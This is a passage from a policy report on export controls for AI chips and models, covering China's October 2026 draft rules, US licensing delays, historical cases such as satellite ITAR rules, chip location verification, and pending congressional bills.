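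Chinese law also leaves more to officials' discretion. American rules set out when a foreign-made product needs a licence, while China's equivalent provides only that the ministry "may" require one, as Geopolitechs points out. A buyer can work out from the American rule whether it needs a licence, at least until BIS changes it, but has to guess what the Chinese ministry will decide.

China's earlier use of rare earths as leverage supports the objection to such threats. China held back shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010, and Japan responded by investing in other sources. Over the next decade, Japan reduced China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. That was a substantial change, but Japan still bought most of its supply from China.

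### China's draft controls on AI

China has restricted AI exports before. According to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*, China added personalised recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports in August 2020, three weeks after President Trump issued an order against the Chinese-owned app TikTok.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed much broader controls, covering 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says they include models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban some exports, such as technology for generating malicious code with AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also lists models trained on sensitive national data and agents that serve national defence.

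Most of the strongest commercial models would fall into a restricted category that needs a licence. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article from a Chinese news magazine, a large model qualifies if it meets any one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion and took only about a tenth of the listed training operations, but 荣 places it in the top ten. The ranking test is hard to plan around because a model's rank falls whenever another company releases a better one.

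What the controls mean for a foreign customer depends on how it gets the model. The ministry explained this in answers to reporters, published in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026):

| How the technology reaches a foreign user | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or research papers that are already public | Outside the controls |
| An app, a website or a programming interface (API) | Outside the controls |
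| A new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| A restricted model on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| An unpublished restricted model installed on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |

The exemption for public technology protects anyone who has already downloaded Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It does not cover Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion parameters but is closed. For future open releases, the ministry promises to grant licences automatically, almost as soon as a company files the paperwork. That should hardly delay a release, but it gives the government an opportunity to block one.

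Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, written that month, said Chinese open models were unlikely to disappear but advised buyers to stop assuming that every future release would be open. The draft export controls of October were milder than those talks suggested. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics, quoted in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026), pointed out that export control usually does not mean an export ban.

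China's commerce ministry gave the public a month to comment, while BIS put its November rule into effect on the day of publication. But without waiting for comments, the ministry has required exporters since 16 October to register transfers of the listed technologies, including those already under way, according to its official notice (商务部, 2026). The requirement also covers Chinese owners who sell control of the technology to a foreigner.

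Beijing had already blocked one such sale. Manus, which makes AI agents, developed its technology in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's state planning agency prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it would stay independent. Beijing still had power over the company after it moved, which matters to customers who might regard a Singaporean supplier as neutral.

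China also offers reliable supply as a reward. The ministry promises members of the World AI Cooperation Organization easier exports for joint projects and shared technology. Members might gain from that, but a supplier that gives its friends better terms can also withdraw those terms.

### What a downloaded model secures

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run them indefinitely. Neither the developer nor the Chinese government can switch off the copy. Of everything the two countries offer, this comes closest to supply that needs no trust, because the buyer already has the product. The other options leave more in the supplier's hands:

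| What the buyer has | What it keeps after a cut-off | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A downloaded model | The model | New versions and fixes |
| A model through an API | Its own data | The model |
| Chips it owns | The chips and their current software | New chips, spare parts and updates |
| Rented chips | Its own data and models | The computing power |

A downloaded model does not improve by itself. A user can retrain it for a particular job, but few could afford to train its successor. If the supplier stops publishing weights, the user's competitors will soon have better or cheaper models. A supplier can stop for purely commercial reasons. Many developers built on Meta's open Llama models, but Meta's recent Muse Ember is closed.

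The download also comes without support. DeepSeek published V4-Pro under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change the model freely but offers no warranty. If someone finds a way to make the model leak customer data, DeepSeek has no duty to fix the flaw. A large company can employ its own engineers or pay a cloud provider for support, while a small hospital or school may be safer with a service that somebody else maintains.

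The model also needs chips to run on. Kimi K3 would fill about ten H200s, and a supplier now needs a US licence to ship them to a Malaysian company. Downloading a Chinese model therefore protects a buyer from Beijing much better than from Washington.

American policy may also limit where a company can use the model. In July 2026 the Trivium China Podcast described Beijing moving to restrict the spread of China's open models abroad, just as Washington moved to restrict their entry into the United States. A foreign company that sells software to US government contractors would have to consider both sets of restrictions.

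### Satellites without American parts

The satellite industry is the best-known case of customers turning away from American technology because of export controls. In 1998, after allegations that American companies had helped China improve its rockets, Congress passed a law that moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's controls to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The change took effect in March 1999 and applied even to sales to allies.

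American satellite exports fell by 40 per cent, from $1.06 billion in 1998 to $637 million in 1999. US companies won 75 per cent of the world's contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999, but only 38 per cent in the first seven months of 2000, according to an industry column in Satellite Today (2000).

The French company Alcatel then announced a satellite free of parts controlled under ITAR. Buyers did not need American permission to use it or launch it on a Chinese rocket. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, according to The Space Review.

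These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the rules. Companies order only a few dozen large commercial satellites a year, so seven months is a short period to judge by. Alcatel's gain of about ten percentage points also accounts for only part of the fall from 75 to 38 per cent. The telecoms industry slumped in the same period, which reduced orders for everyone, although The Space Review notes that American manufacturers did worse than others. The Space Foundation (2019) accepts that the total effect is hard to quantify and that much of the earlier evidence was anecdotal.

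Even so, the case shows that a reputation can outlast the original dispute. CSIS describes 15 years of reports by agencies and industry groups on the harm from ITAR, including a 2007 survey that concluded the rules were significantly affecting American competitiveness. Congress and the State Department eventually loosened the controls on most commercial satellites, but by then foreign manufacturers had spent years promoting the absence of American parts as an advantage.

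### Toolmakers and their Chinese customers

A similar argument applies to the machines that make chips. Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), a CSIS report, found that Chinese factories were replacing American tools with Chinese, Japanese and European ones. By one estimate, Chinese-made tools rose from 21 per cent of the total in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2023. One person in the industry told them that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American components and advertising its machines as outside US export law, much as Alcatel had done with satellites.

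The report acknowledges that public evidence of gains by foreign toolmakers is limited. The American toolmaker Applied Materials, which wants fewer restrictions on its sales, helped pay for the report.

A second CSIS report from the same year, Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, which RAND helped fund, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that sales to China by the three largest American toolmakers had grown faster than their sales elsewhere every year since 2016. It put Chinese suppliers' share of the Chinese market at 9.6 per cent in 2023, or 15 per cent on another estimate, compared with Reinsch's 40 per cent. The figures may differ partly because Allen's is based on the money spent on tools, while Reinsch's seems to be a count of tools.

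Strong sales do not prove that customers are loyal. In 2024 Chinese factories spent $38 billion with five leading American, Japanese and Dutch toolmakers, 66 per cent more than in 2022, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. Allen thinks they were stockpiling before the next round of controls. A buyer who plans to leave may therefore be a supplier's best customer for several years. The long queue for Nvidia's chips does not prove loyalty either.

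The best evidence that fear of being cut off is enough to drive customers away comes from Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese maker of memory chips. In 2019 it began removing American technology from its factories, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on this full time. Allen notes that no significant US controls applied to YMTC then, but the company had seen Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE the year before and expected to be next.

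But Allen doubts that kinder treatment would have kept such customers. In 2015, before the ZTE case, China had already set targets for replacing foreign chipmaking tools. That objection is much weaker for countries such as the UAE and Malaysia, which had no national programme to do without American chips. If either started one, past American cut-offs would be a more likely reason than in China's case.

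Controls can also move jobs abroad while companies keep their Chinese customers. In 2016 the three American toolmakers' sales to China roughly equalled US exports of such machines to China. By 2024 their sales were about three times those exports, because they supplied much of the market from factories abroad. Industry sources told Allen that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that applied only to shipments from the United States.

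### What the controls cost American suppliers

A Federal Reserve Bank of New York study offers stronger evidence than market shares because it compares similar companies. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024; first published as *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*) compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had put on its lists with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but whose customers BIS had not listed. For most measures, the comparison runs from three years before the listing to three years after.

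The affected suppliers' shares fell by 2.5 per cent more than market movements would explain, mostly within a few days of the announcement. The 156 companies lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in all. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to the comparison group. They did not find enough new customers at home or in friendly countries in the following three years.

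The suppliers also withdrew from Chinese customers that were not on any list. They ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with those customers than comparable companies did, and began 60 to 68 per cent fewer relationships with new Chinese customers. The suppliers may have feared future controls or resale to a listed company, according to the paper. Chinese buyers could therefore lose an American supplier even when their orders were legal. Nvidia's halt to server shipments in South-East Asia may have similar effects on customers there.

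The listed Chinese companies mostly replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones. Their existing suppliers from other countries also gained revenue, especially those in countries allied with the United States. The authors call this last result suggestive.

The study measures what happened after a ban, so it doesn't show how many customers leave because they fear one. It also doesn't measure any security benefit. A loss of $130 billion might be justified if the controls held back Chinese weapons, but the study shows that American companies lost a substantial amount and that other countries' companies seem to have gained.

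### Why AI chips are harder to replace

Alcatel could already build a good satellite, and Japanese companies made many of the same tools as American ones. But nobody outside the United States sells an equal substitute for Nvidia's best chips in large numbers, and Nvidia's main rivals, such as AMD, are American too. Reinsch and colleagues similarly oppose broad controls on chipmaking tools with several suppliers, but cite ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which have no competitor, as a prime example of the power of export controls.

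The advantage of a much better product can outweigh a high risk of losing it. Suppose a buyer wants five yearly deliveries of chips, and that each year there is a 10 per cent chance that its supplier stops for good before delivering. On average it will receive:

0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ ≈ 3.7 deliveries

A perfectly dependable rival would have to offer at least 74 per cent as much computing power in each delivery to match that. The required share falls as the first supplier becomes less reliable:

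| Yearly chance of a permanent cut-off | Average deliveries received | Computing power a dependable rival must offer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 | 74% |
| 30% | 1.9 | 39% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 19% |

Huawei's known offers abroad were far below even the last figure. The 3,000 Ascend chips once planned for Malaysia would have had at most about 1 per cent of the computing power of the 35,000 Nvidia chips that Washington authorised for G42. The calculation leaves out the cost of a building left idle after a cut-off. Including it would make a dependable supplier more attractive, but could hardly make up for so large a difference. G42 could therefore reasonably wait for Nvidia chips even if it thought Washington unreliable.

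American export law is also harder to avoid with AI chips than with weapons. A European company could escape ITAR by leaving out American parts. But under the foreign direct product rule, a French or Korean AI chip with no American parts could still need a US licence if the factory used American equipment to make it.

For now, Nvidia loses little when a customer leaves, because others are waiting. This removes one of the usual penalties for unreliable supply. The penalty could return if Chinese production grows or demand for chips falls, and by then buyers might have spent years preparing to switch. In *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, CSIS found that in the first two years of the 2022 controls, chipmakers lost little revenue and toolmakers lost more, but it expected the effect to grow.

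### How other countries hedge

Countries that want to depend less on the United States or China have more choice in models than in chips. The UAE has committed itself to American hardware, but its AI university now builds K2 Think on its own base model instead of Alibaba's Qwen. This makes Emirati developers less exposed if Beijing restricts new model releases. They would still have trouble training a successor if Washington stopped chip exports to the UAE.

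Saudi Arabia keeps more Chinese options open. Humain is buying Nvidia chips, but Huawei has a cloud region in Riyadh, and Saudi officials were more receptive than Emirati ones to its Ascend chips. Such a hedge is useful partly for bargaining, because a government that can point to a Chinese offer may get better terms from Washington without accepting that offer. But if the government seems too close to Huawei, it could lose the American chips it wants more.

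Malaysia's withdrawal of the Ascend announcement showed how little room it has to hedge publicly between American and Chinese suppliers. Cooperation has not earned it an exemption either. BIS included Malaysia in the November 2026 licence requirement even though the country already required permits for exports of American AI chips.

India uses both Chinese and American suppliers. In January 2025 its technology minister said the country would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which keeps users' data in India. The government's subsidised computing programme relies mostly on American chips. In Brazil, Alibaba has announced its first cloud site, which would give local companies a Chinese alternative to Amazon and Microsoft, but US controls on Chinese companies would still apply to Alibaba there.

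European states have protection that most other buyers lack. ASML's machines are as hard to replace as Nvidia's chips, and TSMC needs them to make chips for American designers. If Washington cut off a European ally, it would risk retaliation earlier in the same supply chain. Europe also has its own model developers, such as the French company Mistral, but they train largely on American chips.

### Could a third supplier gain?

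Japan is trying to enter advanced chipmaking through Rapidus, a government-backed company that plans to make chips labelled 2-nanometre. The Institute of Geoeconomics doubts that it can compete with TSMC on scale. Rapidus plans to make small numbers of many different chips, which may make its costs hard to recover, and Japan has few products that need chips this advanced. Even if Rapidus succeeds, it will probably depend on American tools, so its AI chips could fall under US controls like everyone else's.

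A third country has a better chance with models. Training a useful small model takes far fewer chips than training a leading one, and buyers can switch models, as AI Singapore has done with Sea-Lion, much faster than they can replace a data centre. European models have far fewer downloads than Chinese ones, but they give developers an open option from outside both the US and China. If Beijing began to hold back its best releases, Mistral and similar companies would be obvious alternatives, though they would need enough American chips to train models worth switching to.

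## Can approvals be made faster without losing control of the chips?

Buyers want to know in advance whether they will get their chips, while the US government wants to keep track of where the chips end up. Most proposals for faster approval would move some of the checks from before the sale to after it.

Suppose the Malaysian company from the licensing example, which runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, wants 10,000 H200s in five batches over two years, mainly to serve Malaysian banks. At $30,000 a chip, the order would cost $300 million, and the chips' total processing performance (TPP) would be about 158 million. The company's supplier would need a licence under the November 2026 rule.

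### Approving the data centre once

The validated end user programme, which BIS created in 2007, lets approved companies receive certain controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In 2024 BIS opened the programme to data centres, whose operators had to describe their security and customers, accept American inspections and send regular reports. BIS deleted its scheme for approving data centres in advance when it repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, so reviving the scheme would take a new rule.

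With one approval, only the Malaysian company's first review would be slow. If it instead applied for a licence for each batch after the previous one had arrived, and waited the 135 days that CSIS found each time, it would spend 22 months waiting for licences.

The weakness is that a company might take on Chinese customers, get a new owner or move its chips after BIS approves it. Inspections and reports can reveal these changes, but only after the chips have arrived. The operator pays for the guards, records and audits, which favours large companies.

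Companies also cannot fully rely on advance approval, because the government can withdraw it. In 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw the validated status of Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China. The two companies then received licences for one year at a time.

### Capping each country's total

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let most countries each import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s, outside its programme for approved data centres. The Malaysian order would have used a fifth of that. A cap lets officials spend less time assessing how much each order adds to a country's computing power, and lets buyers see how much of the quota is left.

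A cap limits how many chips can leak but does not detect a leak, because 10,000 chips bound for a smuggler count the same as 10,000 bound for a bank. The cap hurts whoever applies after it is full. A uniform cap is also hard to defend once Washington starts making separate deals. Qatar's 300,000 chips, if they were all B200s, would have almost 14 times the processing power that the Diffusion Rule allowed a typical country.

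### Exempting American operators

American cloud companies can already bring chips into Malaysia without a licence if they report the shipments. The Malaysian company could use this exemption by leasing its building to one of them, but it would then be a landlord instead of a cloud provider.

This design is the fastest, and it gives BIS a company it can punish at home. But an American operator can still rent chips to the wrong customer, and diversion also happens inside the United States. Local cloud companies also lose business under this design.

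The Chip Security Act, a bill to make exported chips easier to trace, could widen the American advantage. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version of the bill, would have let US-headquartered operators comply by periodically certifying that all their chips were accounted for. A Malaysian operator would have had to use another method, such as audits or electronic checks.

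### Deadlines and more staff

BIS already has a 90-day limit for handling licence applications, but it can pause the count for many reasons. Congress could restrict those pauses, or require that an application be approved automatically if BIS misses the deadline. BIS already treats another department's silence as consent, so automatic approval would apply the same principle to BIS.

Automatic approval would be risky while BIS has thousands of applications waiting. Some dangerous sales would go through because nobody had read the application, and officials short of time might refuse difficult cases to be safe. A milder reform would require BIS to give a reason and a new date whenever it missed a deadline. The Malaysian company might wait just as long, but it could tell its builders and bankers what to expect.

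More staff would reduce the wait without weakening the review. BIS finished about 30,500 applications in 2025, and the unit that handles them had around 218 posts, or about 140 applications per post. At that rate, clearing the estimated 4,100 applications added to the backlog that year would take:

4,100 ÷ 140 ≈ 29 people for one year

If each new officer cost $200,000, the total would be about $6 million, or 2 per cent of the price of the Malaysian order. The real cost would be higher, because new officers need training and the government has to pay well to keep chip specialists. Taxpayers would pay, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids BIS from charging applicants a fee.

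Hiring more reviewers would help the Malaysian company if a staff shortage were delaying its application, but not if officials were holding it until they knew the outcome of trade talks.

### How a chip can prove where it is

Quick approvals would be less risky if licensing officers could later confirm that the chips were still in Malaysia. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) compares several ways of doing this and finds timing signals the most promising.

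A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a cryptographic key unique to it, which shows that the right chip answered. The server measures the round trip, and because no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 kilometres. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from a chip in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Even at the speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 kilometres away, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

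A slow reply proves much less about where the chip is, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the cable may take an indirect route. Taking the fastest of many replies helps, and so does combining replies from several servers, each of which rules out a different area.

### What the trials show

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes a trial in which a small team of data-centre security specialists located Nvidia H100s with this method. It puts the method's median accuracy at about 60 miles, enough to identify the country almost every time. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best case at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

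Either figure is good enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to reliably distinguish a data centre in Johor from one just across the strait in Singapore. This is a problem because BIS licenses particular buyers and sites. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding satellite signals where users are close to a controlled country, though this would mean paying for antennas and access.

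The equipment should be fairly cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers could cover the world. It also quotes a former Intel firmware engineer who thinks Nvidia could add the feature without much work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the method as highly feasible but allows two to four years for it. The difference may come from how much tamper resistance each estimate assumes. A trial with a cooperative owner shows that the method works, but a smuggler would not cooperate. Voltgrid News cites a warning that well-resourced adversaries could fake a chip's location.

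Nvidia already has a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, and its new compliance measures require specialised cloud companies outside the United States to use it, though Nvidia gave no starting date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, which is under 2 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. It relies on signed identity reports, which reportedly work only on Blackwell and newer chips and so would not cover the H200s in the Malaysian order. The obstacle is probably Nvidia's software support rather than the older chips themselves, since the outside team used H100s.

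Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rented the Malaysian chips, the timing would not change, so BIS would still need customer records. The checks cover only chips built to support them. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. A tracking feature on Nvidia's products would not have exposed that.

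### Fears of hidden controls

Nvidia opposed government-mandated features with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable it remotely. Opponents worry that any feature that reports to outsiders gives attackers something to exploit, and that a government that can locate a chip may later want to switch it off.

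The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill forbids such features, but the wording it quotes says only that the law may not be read as *requiring* a kill switch, or a geofence that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. That would prevent BIS from citing the Act to demand either feature, but would not by itself stop a company from adding one.

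Nvidia has also weakened its own objection. According to Newsroom America's November summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the company had privately told Representative Bill Foster that tracking was technically feasible. Weeks after that summary, Nvidia made its own tracking tool compulsory for some foreign customers.

Chinese officials have a different reason to object. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it cited calls in Congress to track exported chips. Even without a kill switch, American officials could use a tracking system to learn roughly where Chinese companies keep their licensed chips and how many still work. Beijing has good reason to oppose that, and no wording in an American law is likely to reassure it. A tracking requirement could therefore lead China to refuse more American chips, which would trouble supporters of the sales much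 more than opponents.

Friendly governments may have doubts too. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies have commercial reasons to verify location but argues that a government mandate would make buyers question the privacy and reliability of American technology. An independent body could run the landmark servers and publish the code, so buyers could check what the chips send. This would ease suspicion of hidden features, but not discomfort with having to report to another country.

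### The four bills in Congress

Three chip bills were in the negotiated text of the annual defence bill as of 9 December 2026. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so supporters of other measures often try to attach them to it. The text came out on 8 December and was due to go to the House Rules Committee the next day, before final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

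| Bill | What it would do | Status on 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | In the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | In the defence bill |
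| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines for China, including those from Dutch and Japanese companies | In the defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to the use of chips over a network | Passed by the House on 12 January; not one of the three acts in the defence bill |

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act also has provisions on remote access, backed by Senator Dave McCormick. If the Act passes, it could therefore achieve part of the fourth bill's purpose even if that bill fails.

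Senator Jim Banks added the AI Overwatch Act to the Senate's version in July, and Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia had helped get a similar measure dropped a year earlier. This time the last key lawmaker, Senate banking chairman Tim Scott, gave his approval on 3 December, shortly before he questioned Jensen Huang in public.

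### Which bills would slow approvals

The 18-month ban would make it clear to Chinese buyers that they could not get Blackwell chips. The White House could no longer offer those chips in summit negotiations, and companies could plan accordingly. The 30-day review would make sales of weaker chips such as the H200 less certain, because a buyer with BIS's approval would still have to wait for Congress. Congress has long had a similar power over major arms sales, but by 2025 it had never stopped one by passing a resolution of disapproval. The review would therefore probably delay chip sales by a month more often than it blocked them.

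The Chip Security Act would affect the Malaysian order directly. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March gave the Commerce Department up to a year to introduce the tracking requirement. The company could receive its first batches without a tracking mechanism and its last with one, and might not know for months which mechanism to prepare for. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the March text for allowing "periodic" inspections, which a dishonest operator could prepare for, instead of random ones. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but surprise matters in any kind of inspection.

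Tracking would speed up approvals only if BIS rewarded it, for instance with quicker decisions for companies whose earlier chips are where they should be. Otherwise it would just add another condition to the current review.

The MATCH Act would not apply to the Malaysian data centre, but could slow its licence by giving BIS more work. An earlier version would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China. Negotiators changed that to a requirement for US permission, so BIS would have to decide on repairs as well as sales. Allies would have 150 days to bring their own controls into line. Foreign companies' existing factories in China are exempt from the new equipment controls, according to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper 부산일보. The exemption gives Samsung and SK Hynix back some of the certainty they had before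 losing their validated status.

A law on remote access could settle whether BIS may regulate chip rental directly, rather than only indirectly as it does now. This would help operators who want legal certainty, even if it meant more of them needed licences.

### What the different groups want

Nvidia says Congress and the administration should decide which chips companies may sell to countries of concern and in what quantities, and adapt the limits as technology advances. It has a point, because a fixed limit becomes easier to exceed with every generation of chips, though frequent changes make it harder to plan around supply. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants Congress to protect the industry by leaving the chip controls out of the defence bill. Nvidia would lose little immediately from the controls, since it has told investors to expect no revenue from China. ASML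 has more at stake, as it expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

Smaller cloud companies want the same treatment as American ones. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that they must already disclose their customers before Nvidia allocates them any chips, and that Nvidia can take chips back if a data centre runs late. A Malaysian company that keeps such customer records, and whose chips are shown by location checks to be in the right place, could give BIS much of what it gets from an American operator. The company's owner would still be beyond the reach of American courts, though BIS could stop future deliveries.

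AI laboratories' interests depend on where they get their computing power. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE and gains from quick approvals there. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants action against smuggling and remote access, because a lead over China could give developers time to work on safety. Delaying a bank's data centre in Malaysia lengthens that lead only if some of its chips would otherwise have helped Chinese developers, so Amodei's argument supports better checks more than longer waits for approval.

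Security analysts want to know where chips go after export. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, for the Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) writes that "we have no idea where they go". Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress argues in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that verification would let Washington sell more chips and still enforce its controls. That is plausible for ordinary smuggling, but remote access would remain a problem.

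Importing governments want supply they can plan on and some say in how Washington monitors their data centres. Malaysia is hedging. Techkoll reported on 9 December that the country was building two separate sovereign AI systems, one with American technology and the other with Chinese. If American approval becomes faster but brings more surveillance, the Chinese system may still appeal for sensitive government work, even with weaker chips.

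### Releasing chips in stages

BIS could combine several of these designs for the Malaysian company. It would review the company once and approve all 10,000 chips, but release them in batches of 2,000. Each later batch would ship once location checks had shown the earlier chips were near Kuala Lumpur and the company had shown its customer records and allowed officials to visit without warning.

If the company turned out to be a front for smugglers, BIS would lose control of 2,000 chips instead of 10,000. That would still be serious, since 2,000 H200s have more than twice the processing power that a data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. BIS could make the first batch smaller for companies it knows less well.

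Staged release suits a company that adds capacity as its business grows, but it would be much less useful to one that needs all 10,000 chips at once to train a large model. BIS would also need enough staff to check the earlier chips promptly. Otherwise, after waiting for approval, the company would have to wait again before each of the four later batches.
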